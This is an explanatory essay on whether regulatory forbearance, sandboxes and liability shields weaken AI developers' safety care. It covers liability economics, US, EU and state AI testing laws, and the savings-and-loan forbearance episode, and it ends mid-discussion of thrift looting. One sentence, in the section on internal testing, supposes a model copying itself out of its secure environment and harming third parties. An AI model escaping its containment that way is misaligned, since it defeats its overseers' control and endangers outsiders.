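# Does regulatory forbearance during testing weaken developers' incentives for AI safety?

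## What regulatory forbearance is and how it could change a developer's care

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision not to apply or enforce a rule for a time, without repealing it. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and consumer agencies have long used it, often because a rule fits a particular case badly. Governments now offer it and related kinds of relief to artificial intelligence (AI) developers that want to test new systems.

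The worry is that forbearance will reduce a developer's care, meaning the money it spends and the delay it accepts to make harm less likely or less severe. Rules, penalties and lawsuits all give a firm reasons to take care, and forbearance removes some of those reasons when people know least about the system. Supporters answer that testing under forbearance teaches firms and regulators things that make the finished product safer. The effect on care depends largely on what the forbearance removes, and the names agencies give it are a poor guide to that.

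### What each kind of relief removes

Nielson (2018), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, surveyed nine US federal agencies and found that even common words such as "waiver" and "exemption" lack shared definitions. The Office of Financial Research, a US agency that collects financial data, uses "waiver" for a promise about enforcement. Under its *Limited Waiver Policy for Certain NCCBR Category 2 Reporters*, the office promises not to pursue remedies against certain companies that fail to report, if they first send in a signed statement.

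A waiver in the stricter sense formally allows a named firm to disregard a stated rule, usually for a fixed term and on conditions. The firm does not break the rule while the waiver lasts. A no-action letter gives a firm less relief because the rule still applies. An agency or its staff states in writing that it does not intend to act against the firm over described conduct, but that statement does not bind other agencies or injured customers.

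A regulator can use enforcement discretion even more loosely, without sending a letter to any particular firm. In April 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) kept a rule requiring some financial companies to register with it, but announced that it would concentrate on "pressing threats to consumers". According to Reg Report's *Nonbanks subject to bureau's registration rule unlikely to face enforcement actions* (2025), companies that missed the registration deadlines could expect little or no action.

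A liability shield is a law that removes or limits a firm's duty to pay the people it harms. It can leave every safety rule and every regulator's penalty in place. A safe harbor protects a firm from penalties or lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, so it may resemble either forbearance or a liability shield. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor for developers that join a private oversight scheme. It would protect them from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when users misuse their models. In a weaker version, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless a victim rebutted this with evidence. Consumer protection and civil rights statutes would still apply.

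The forms also differ in how easily anyone can challenge them in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the drugs that states used for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* cites the case in a note. Courts can more readily review an agency's decision to authorise otherwise unlawful conduct in advance, by waiver or exemption, though Nielson found that hardly anyone sues over such decisions.

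Such relief is more common than the public argument about overregulation suggests. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) counted words in US federal law and found roughly one that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They separate carveouts, which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category, from dispensations, such as waivers and no-action letters, which an agency grants case by case afterwards. One of their examples of a carveout shows how hard it is to judge such relief by its results. The FDA lets makers of medical devices skip full review if a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one, and 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009 involved products that had taken this route. But most devices take this route, so the figure does not establish that lighter review made them worse.

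A regulatory sandbox combines some of these forms with supervision. The regulator relaxes some rules and monitors firms as they test products, typically on a limited number of customers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that the UK Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015 and that more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. Unlike a bare waiver, a sandbox limits how many people the product can reach, gives the regulator results as testing proceeds, and provides a natural point at which to decide whether the product goes further.

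### Testing indoors and testing on the public

"Testing" covers two activities with quite different risks. Internal testing happens before release and without outside users. In experimental deployment, real people use the system, or have it used on them, while it is officially still on trial. Guerreiro and colleagues draw a similar line between red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to probe a system for weaknesses, and beta testing, in which a limited group of users tries it. Their recent example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model while learning about the risks.

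Experimental deployment exposes outsiders to some of the risk from the first day, whereas internal testing mostly endangers the developer's own property and staff unless the system escapes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* mentions the possibility that a model in internal use copies itself out of its secure environment and injures third parties. The paper's proposed safe harbor would not cover such an accident, because no user misused the model.

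### How liability produces care

A firm can be held liable for an accident under two legal standards. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Negligence is the usual standard. Strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting and keeping pet tigers as examples, then extends the reasoning to the most advanced AI. US product liability is strict in name, but according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has moved towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings. The injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, or that the warning was inadequate. If a court treated an AI model as a product at all, someone suing over its design would probably also have to show that a reasonable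 alternative existed.

The standard economic account of how these rules affect behaviour comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A firm chooses its level of care, x, to make the following sum as small as possible:

c(x) + s · p(x) · H

Here c is the cost of care, p the chance of harm, which falls as care rises, H the size of the harm, and s the share of the harm that the firm expects to pay. The total cost to society is the same sum with s equal to one, since someone bears all the harm whether or not the firm does. A firm with s below one spends too little on care, because it stops when another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar in expected payments, even if that dollar would spare other people several dollars of loss.

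Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, bases s on the chance that victims sue and the fraction of the harm that the firm's assets can cover. Suppose a firm has $40 million, could cause $100 million of harm, and expects victims to sue half the time. It can pay for 40% of the harm, so s is half of 40%, or 20%. Such a firm is partly judgment-proof, meaning it has too little wealth or insurance to pay for all the harm it might cause.

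Now put a safeguard on sale for $1 million. Without it, the chance of a $100 million harm is 5%, and with it, 2%. Expected harm falls from $5 million to $2 million, so the safeguard is worth $3 million to society and costs a third of that. Under strict liability:

- A firm that pays for all harm faces an expected cost of $5 million without the safeguard and $3 million with it ($1 million for the safeguard plus $2 million in expected payments). It buys.
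- A firm that pays for 20% faces $1 million without the safeguard and $1.4 million with it. It does not buy.

The break-even share is one third, where the $3 million reduction in expected harm saves the firm exactly the $1 million it spends.

Under negligence, a firm that buys the safeguard has taken due care and owes nothing even if the accident happens. It therefore compares $1 million with s times $5 million, so the break-even share drops to one fifth and the 20% firm is indifferent. Negligence can thus induce care in poorer firms than strict liability can. Shavell (2005) makes this point in general form in *Liability for Accidents*.

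Negligence also has weaknesses. A court can only require precautions that it can observe and evaluate, and the rule does little to limit how much of an activity a firm does. Even with the safeguard, each trial in the example has an expected harm of $2 million. A developer that always takes due care pays none of it, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer trials or enrol fewer people.

### What happens when a regulator waives the rule

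If a regulation requires the safeguard, the firm that pays for all harm buys it, as it would have anyway. The firm that pays for only 20% of harm now buys it too, as long as the expected penalty for not buying it exceeds the $400,000 it would save. When a rule and liability both apply, each firm takes the level of care the rule requires or the level its own liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

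Waiving the rule therefore changes nothing for the first firm and removes the second firm's only reason to buy the safeguard. A no-action letter has the same effect on care if the firm trusts it, because the expected penalty drops to zero. Under a full liability shield, both firms keep the safeguard while the rule stands, but the fully exposed firm loses its reason to do more than the rule requires.

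| What stays in force | Firm that pays for all harm | Firm that pays for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and strict liability | Buys | Buys, because of the rule |
| Strict liability only (rule waived) | Buys | Does not buy |
| Rule only (full liability shield) | Buys, because of the rule | Buys, because of the rule |
| Neither | Does not buy | Does not buy |

How far care falls after a waiver depends on how much care liability already induces. Shavell's 1983 paper illustrates this with a numerical example in which firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The regulator knows that range but cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one standard for all of them. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard is $70 of care. It affects only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000, because liability already leads the others to take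 more care than that. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the best standard is $86.12 and it affects every firm. A waiver would therefore have little effect in the first industry but would reduce every firm's care in the second.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. The second and third make up s. The simple example leaves out the first, which matters for experimental technology because a firm acts on the risk it believes in. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that AI developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. If a developer in the example believes that both chances of harm are half their true size, it expects the safeguard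 to prevent $1.5 million of harm, and its break-even share under strict liability doubles to two thirds. A firm that would pay for half the harm would then decline a safeguard that it would have bought with an accurate view of the risk.

Several companies often stand between an AI model and the person it harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law to this chain. On that analysis, a party that could reduce the harm but bears none of the loss will tend to underinvest in prevention. Relief for the model's developer may therefore reduce prevention in ways that companies further down the chain cannot make up for.

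But more liability does not always increase safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider of an AI model liable raises safety investment directly but lowers it indirectly, by cutting the profits that pay for it. Either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees and its safety investment does not change. This is a reason to doubt that a given change in liability always changes care by the same amount, though the result is theoretical and does not show how often the indirect effect would be larger.

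### Three channels

In the example so far, relief changes a firm's incentives, meaning what it gains or loses by taking care. The 20% firm is a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A firm that is already insolvent may go further and seek out bad bets, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Relief can also act by changing what information reaches the regulator and which firms take part.

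In Shavell's model, the regulator sets a crude uniform standard because it cannot see each firm's risk. A supervised test might let it set a better one. Guerreiro and colleagues model a case where neither the developer nor the regulator knows how harmful a new system will be, but a trial on a limited number of users may produce evidence that both can see. The best policy in their model is to allow full release when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of users, reviews the results, and then permits wider release or orders withdrawal. This policy does better than a simple tax on each licence sold because the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer privately is.

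The result supports supervised trials more than it supports regulatory relief, because the cap in the model is an extra restriction on a developer who might have released to everyone at once. The developer in the model also chooses only how many people get the system, not how safe to make it, so the model can't show whether care falls during the trial. The second stage also requires a release that the regulator can undo. If the regulator can't undo it, the best policy is a single decision to allow or forbid the release.

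Nielson suggests that when an agency grants many similar requests for relief, it should take this as a sign that the rule needs review, and perhaps change the rule for everyone.

Relief mostly goes to firms that ask for it. Three of the agencies in Nielson's survey never grant a waiver without a request, and two others had each done so once. Some agencies granted nearly every request, while the mine safety agency granted about 36%. The sample is small and includes only agencies that chose to answer, but the reliance on requests matters for developers' care because the firms with the most to gain from relief will be the first to apply.

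In the worked example, the firm that pays for all the harm it causes gains nothing from a waiver, because it wants the safeguard anyway. The firm that pays for only 20% of the harm it causes gains $400,000. A third firm would pay for all the harm it caused but could cause only $20 million of it. For this firm, the safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $600,000 of expected harm, so a waiver leaves both the firm and society $400,000 better off. The third firm and the 20% firm gain the same amount from a waiver and can make the same complaint about the rule's cost, but granting one to the 20% firm leaves society $2 million worse off. To tell them apart, the regulator has to look at how much harm each could cause and what assets and insurance it has to cover that harm.

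## What AI developers are excused from while they test

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in Utah and Texas already offer developers some relief while they test AI systems, and a bill in the US Congress would create a federal programme. All four mainly set aside rules or penalties and still let injured people sue. In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have done the reverse, barring most lawsuits over the worst AI disasters without waiving any safety rules.

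### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to temporarily waive or modify federal rules that obstruct an AI product. The company could then test the product or provide it to consumers "on a limited basis", though the bill sets no cap on the number of consumers.

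The bill's full text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would allow waivers of almost any federal agency's rules, including guidance documents and rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. Kraus (2026) explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the programme could not waive federal statutes or state laws.

This limit would make some waivers less effective than they seem. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked OSTP to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down a loan application, because some AI models are hard to interpret. But a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, so lenders would still have to provide one even if the agency waived its regulation. A waiver would have more effect on the other targets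 Kraus mentions, such as transport regulations that assume a human driver and the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models.

An applicant must describe the foreseeable risks of waiving each rule and explain how it would reduce them and why the benefits outweigh them. OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the agencies that enforce the rules. Each agency then has 90 days to decide and can ask for one 30-day extension. If an agency misses the deadline, OSTP must presume that it does not object.

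An agency's failure to respond would also weaken the conditions on the test. A waiver takes effect only after the company signs an agreement with OSTP and the agency that sets out how the company will reduce the risks listed in the agency's written decision. The company must also warn consumers about those risks. If the agency never responds, there is no written decision to list the risks, and the bill does not specify where the list would then come from.

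If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP. OSTP then has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns, and it can approve the application itself. OSTP can also apply for waivers on its own initiative, and Kraus notes that if an agency refused one, OSTP could appeal and then rule on its own appeal. Any company may apply to use a waiver granted to OSTP.

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for up to ten years. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. Ten years is a long time to test an AI product, so a company that kept renewing would be running an ordinary business exempt from the waived rule.

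While the waiver lasts, the company must report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. It has 72 hours from the incident to do so, even if it learns of the harm later. It also sends OSTP a report shortly after the waiver starts, around the halfway point and before it ends. Each report gives the number of consumers, any unexpected risks and any harm the company had to repair.

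These reports could help a regulator write better rules, but the bill directs OSTP mainly towards removing them. Every year OSTP would recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could act on the list by simple majority in both houses. Kraus writes that self-driving cars, for example, arguably need new standards rather than none, and that the bill may be wrong not to favour amending rules over repealing them.

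Under the SANDBOX Act, a company that has a waiver and keeps to its agreement faces no civil or criminal enforcement of the waived rule, and no agency can fine it or suspend its licence for breaking that rule. The law firm Steptoe accordingly calls the proposal a "government-wide enforcement discretion program". Some commentary describes the Act as liability protection, but the text doesn't support this, because a waiver cannot remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop a practice. The company must also state publicly that it is "not immune from existing civil liability" for loss or damage that the product causes.

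The clause that preserves lawsuits mentions only consumers, and only actual damages and equitable remedies, so it does not expressly protect a bystander's claim or an award of punitive damages. Most such claims should survive anyway, because waivers cover only agency rules and the bill leaves all other law unchanged. But a waiver might still make some cases harder to win. Many US courts treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence or proof of negligence, and a company with a waiver can argue that it did not breach the regulation. The waiver would then remove the rule and also lower s, the share of the harm the firm expects to pay.

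Otherwise the bill waives the rule and leaves liability in place, so the main worry is firms that could pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. Agencies would have trouble spotting such firms because the bill requires applicants to disclose criminal convictions and expected benefits, but not assets or insurance.

OSTP would also have little power to stop a dangerous test quickly. It could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement, and would first have to give the company at least 30 days to correct the problem. If a product proved more dangerous than expected but the company had complied with its agreement, the bill would give OSTP no express power to end the waiver early. Agencies could still use their powers under laws the waiver doesn't cover.

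AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but it still draws opposition. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which attacks the bill as a route to broad deregulation.

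A narrower version appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency that proposed "AI Innovation Labs" where financial companies could test AI under relaxed oversight. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026), 78 organisations asked Senate leaders in August 2026 to remove the labs, arguing that companies should develop AI under existing consumer protection, civil rights and financial rules. The Senate failed to advance the whole bill in September, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*.

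### The EU's AI Act

The EU's sandboxes relax rules much less than the SANDBOX Act would. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a developer agrees a plan with a national authority, then develops and tests its system under that authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority advises the developer on how to meet the Act's requirements but does not waive them.

The developer's main legal protection in a sandbox is a safe harbor from fines. Article 57(12) spares it administrative fines for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Outside a sandbox, fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The protection can extend to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise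 the test and gave guidance.

Article 57(12) also keeps the developer liable under existing EU and national law for damage the experiment causes to third parties. It creates no new right to compensation, so victims still have to prove their case under whatever liability law applies.

Supervisors keep more control under the Act than under the American bill. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must reduce it, and the authority can suspend the test or end it permanently if no effective remedy exists. The Act sets no maximum length for a stay in a sandbox. The period should suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

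Besides protection from fines, developers get a report from the authority at the end of testing on what they did and learned. The bodies that later check the product must take this report positively into account, so a careful test can shorten the route to market. Article 59 also relaxes the usual rules on personal data. Developers of some systems that serve a substantial public interest, in areas such as health, may reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose, under strict conditions on security and deletion.

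Most internal testing needs no sandbox. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until a developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Developers do not have to apply for either exclusion, no authority supervises them under the Act, and neither exclusion has an end date. Other EU law and liability for harm still apply.

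The exclusion for testing can end before a system reaches the market, because putting the system into service also ends it. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it first supplies the system for use or starts using it itself for its intended purpose. A developer that begins to rely on an unreleased system for its ordinary work may therefore lose the exclusion.

Article 2(8) also expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions from its exemption. A developer that wants to test a high-risk system on people outside a sandbox must follow Article 60, which covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The SANDBOX Act also treats silence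 as approval, but only after 90 days.

The conditions that follow are much tighter, however:

- The test can last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Act makes an exception to consent for some law enforcement tests.
- The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
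- The developer must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage.

The requirement that the developer be able to reverse the system's decisions resembles the reversible release in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. It works better for a hiring recommendation than for a physical injury, which is harder to undo.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Until those dates, protection from fines for breaching these duties has little value, because the duties do not yet apply. The delay is broader relief than any sandbox offers, because every developer of such systems gets it without having to request it, whether or not it is testing anything, and no authority collects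 test results in return.

The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal, from November 2025, would have let the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for certain systems built on general-purpose models. It would also have allowed real-world testing outside sandboxes for more kinds of high-risk products, including those covered by EU product safety laws.

### Utah and Texas

Kraus lists AI sandboxes in operation or preparation in Utah, Texas, Spain, Brazil, Singapore and the UK. Utah and Texas can waive only their own laws, so federal rules still bind the companies that take part there.

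Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies and relevant state agencies. An agreement can reduce fines, give a company time to correct a violation before any penalty applies, and specify when the company must repay users. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. It limits who can use the product and where, and lists the safeguards the company must have. Any legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies, including the ordinary law under which injured people sue.

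Unlike the SANDBOX Act, Utah's law requires applicants to show that they have enough money to meet their obligations during the test. This helps screen out judgment-proof companies, but how much it helps depends on how the office interprets "obligations". A company might have enough to run a pilot properly and still be unable to pay for a serious accident.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot agreement that let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines, excluding controlled substances, without a doctor approving each one. Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone, and that the company had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI. The state thus relaxed a rule about who may make a medical decision, while the company arranged a way to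 pay patients whom the system harmed. Such insurance raises s for a small company, but the insurer bears the loss and has to use premiums and conditions to make the company careful.

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require, and the department can extend the period for good cause. The company must explain in its application how the system could affect consumers, privacy and public safety, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then reports every three months on how the system performs and handles risks, and on feedback from the people the system affects.

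During the test, the state attorney general cannot bring charges for breaches of the waived laws, and state agencies cannot fine the company or suspend its licence over them. The department cannot waive the Act's central prohibitions, such as the bans on building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk to public safety. The protection does not bar private lawsuits, but the Act gives individuals no right to sue for breaches of it, so a victim has to rely on other law, such as negligence.

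The SANDBOX Act would link such programmes to the federal one. OSTP would have to accept joint applications, so a company could ask for relief from state and federal rules at the same time.

### Illinois's proposed liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have changed liability law without changing regulators' rules. It would have protected developers of "frontier models" from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines frontier models as AI models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

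A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer would owe nothing for such a disaster unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so ordinary negligence would no longer be enough. Smaller harms would remain under the usual law, which creates an odd cutoff. If a negligent developer's model enabled a chemical attack that did limited property damage, the victims could still sue for negligence if the attack killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100.

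To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and whether it uses outside assessors. The developer would choose the tests and thresholds itself, and could redact the document to protect security and trade secrets. The bill set no minimum level of safety, and its only penalty for publishing nothing was to withhold the shield.

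A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety and security requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that let a US federal agency evaluate its models. The agency had to have access to the models, but the shield did not depend on the results of the evaluation.

The bill covered more than testing and had no end date, though it would stop applying if federal law imposed overlapping requirements. It fitted testing rather badly, because the developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model and publish its transparency report at the time of release. A model that caused a disaster during internal testing would not have been released, so its developer would probably have needed one of the alternative routes to claim the shield. After release, the shield would no longer depend on following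 the protocol, although the protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor the model for critical harm.

SB 3444 would have set s to zero for a negligent developer in disasters above the threshold. Only rules could then have made the developer take care, and the bill itself required no safeguards. Its conditions would have given developers a reason to write a protocol and follow it until release, but how much care this produced would have depended on what they chose to promise.

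Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026. Cutinello, who reported on its presentation in the state senate, described it as an initiative of OpenAI. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate liability for catastrophes and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI.

OpenAI then changed its public position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony in May, according to an account in the newsletter Transformer that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes. She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

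The Illinois senate extended SB3444's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. That happened on May 22, 2026, and is the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their term ends in January 2027.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both endorsed it. Its predecessor, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune. But CNHI reports that amendments to SB 315 clarified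 that it creates no civil liability. Unlike a liability shield, the law lets victims keep any claim they already had.

### The instruments by what they remove

Of these instruments, only the Illinois bill would take away victims' claims. The others differ mainly in whether they lift the rule itself or just the penalty for breaking it, and in how closely anyone watches the test.

| Instrument | What it removes | What it leaves in force | Duration | Status in December 2026 |
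|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Chosen federal agency rules and their enforcement | Statutes, state law, civil liability | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Stalled in the US Senate |
| Texas sandbox | Chosen state rules, licensing and enforcement | The Act's core prohibitions, federal law, private lawsuits | Up to 36 months, extendable | In force |
| Utah mitigation agreement | Some state requirements or penalties, as agreed | All other law, including private lawsuits | 12 months, extendable once | In force |
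| EU research and testing exclusion | The AI Act as a whole | Other EU law, national law, civil liability | Until the system reaches the market or enters service | In force |
| EU real-world testing (Article 60) | The need to meet all high-risk requirements before the trial | Consent, incident reports, civil liability | 6 months, extendable by 6 | In force, though the main high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
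| EU sandbox (Article 57) | Fines, if the developer follows guidance in good faith | The Act's requirements, power to stop the test, civil liability | Varies with the project | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Regulators' rules, liability for smaller harms | No fixed end | Stalled in the state senate |

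## The case that relief makes developers take more risk

This argument is most fully developed in banking. In the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of savings and loans, also called thrifts, stay open without the capital the rules required. These lenders took deposits and mostly made home loans. A lender's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

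The economist Edward Kane argued that the regulators were betting with other people's money. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, wrote that the government had in effect "nationalized the downside risk and privatized the upside gains". The owners of a weak lender kept the gains if it recovered, while the government, which insured the deposits, took the losses if it didn't.

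### Why regulators make the bet

*How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) models an official who knows that lenders have lost more than the deposit insurance fund can pay. The official can admit this and push for reform, or hide it and hope for what Kane calls a "clean getaway" to a better job. In his numerical example, a getaway is worth twice as much to the official's career as an admission, and three times as much as being in office during a collapse.

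Suppose an official's payoff is 6 for hiding a problem and getting away with it, 3 for admitting it, and 2 for hiding it and then facing a collapse. If p is the chance of getting away with it, hiding the problem is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) on average. That is more than 3 whenever p is above one quarter, so an official who expected a 70% chance of collapse would still hide the problem.

The official can also have much better odds than the lenders, because the lenders have to recover, whereas the official only needs the losses to stay hidden until he or she changes jobs. But hidden losses tend to grow, and Kane argues that exposure becomes more likely the longer a cover-up lasts. In 1980, Ohio state examiners found that Home State Savings Bank was dealing too heavily with a dubious securities firm. The losses were still small and the examiners recommended immediate action, but successive heads of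 their agency held off. The bank failed in 1985, mainly because of $145 million in losses from those dealings.

To make the incentive clear, Kane assumed that officials were selfish and short-sighted. DeGennaro and Thomson add two less cynical reasons for forbearance in the early 1980s, though taxpayers carried the same risk whatever the motive. High interest rates had caused most of the losses, so regulators could hope that lower rates would reverse them, and the federal insurer did not have enough money to close every insolvent thrift.

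### Why an insolvent lender gambles

Forbearance also lets the lender's owners make their own bet. Suppose a lender owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 95. If the regulator closes it now, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 5.

Suppose instead that the regulator lets the lender stay open, and the owners find a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 30 and an 80% chance of losing 15. It loses 6 on average, so it makes no sense for anyone who bears the whole result. If the gamble succeeds, the lender's assets rise to 125 and the owners keep 25. If it fails, assets fall to 80, the owners still have nothing, and the insurer pays 20. The gamble raises the owners' expected stake from 0 to 5 and the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 16.

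A lender with assets of 110 would turn down the same gamble, because its owners already have 10 and the gamble would give them 8 on average (40 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed).

| Lender's assets | Owners' expected stake: no gamble | Owners' expected stake: gamble | Insurer's expected loss: no gamble | Insurer's expected loss: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 105 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
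| 110 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Owners are tempted to gamble when they have little or nothing left to lose. The lender with 105 is solvent, but its owners still gain by gambling, as they would with any cushion below 7.5. Requiring every lender to hold at least 8 in capital would therefore prevent this gamble, and a regulator who waived the requirement would bring it back.

Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, compares such gambles to the "Hail Mary" pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of a losing football game. He adds that managers have an incentive similar to that of owners, because another failure would do little further damage to the career of someone already running a ruined firm, while an unlikely rescue would make that person famous.

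Firms that gamble can also weaken sound competitors. In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, Kane and Yu (1994) argue that insolvent thrifts offered too much for deposits and risky projects, which cut profits across the industry. In the example, a competitor with a cushion of 10 might lose enough business that its cushion falls below 7.5 and it starts gambling too. But thrifts with an incentive to gamble did not always do so. Kane and Yu acknowledge a study by George Benston and Mike Carhill which found that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risk.

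### Owners who profit from failure

In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue that gambling doesn't fully explain how thrifts behaved. An owner hoping for a lucky win would still want to know who was borrowing the money, yet many thrifts kept poor records and didn't have borrowers fill out loan applications. Akerlof and Romer suggest that some owners expected their firm to fail and set out to extract as much as they could first.

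Their simplest model compares what a firm is truly worth with the most that the rules allow its owners to take out. If the firm is worth more, the owners run it properly. If they can take out more than it is worth, they borrow the money, pay themselves and let the firm default.

The lender with assets of 110 is worth 10 after debts. If lax accounting rules let its owners pay themselves 15, they can borrow that amount from insured depositors and leave the insurer to cover a shortfall of 5. The insurer's final loss may be much higher, because the owners no longer care about future profits and will accept any deal that increases what they can take now. The same owners refused the gamble, so looting can tempt owners even when their firm is healthy.

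An owner could extract value from a thrift through a deal that looked legitimate. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation gave San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a thrift it owned, a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the exchange. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had negative value.

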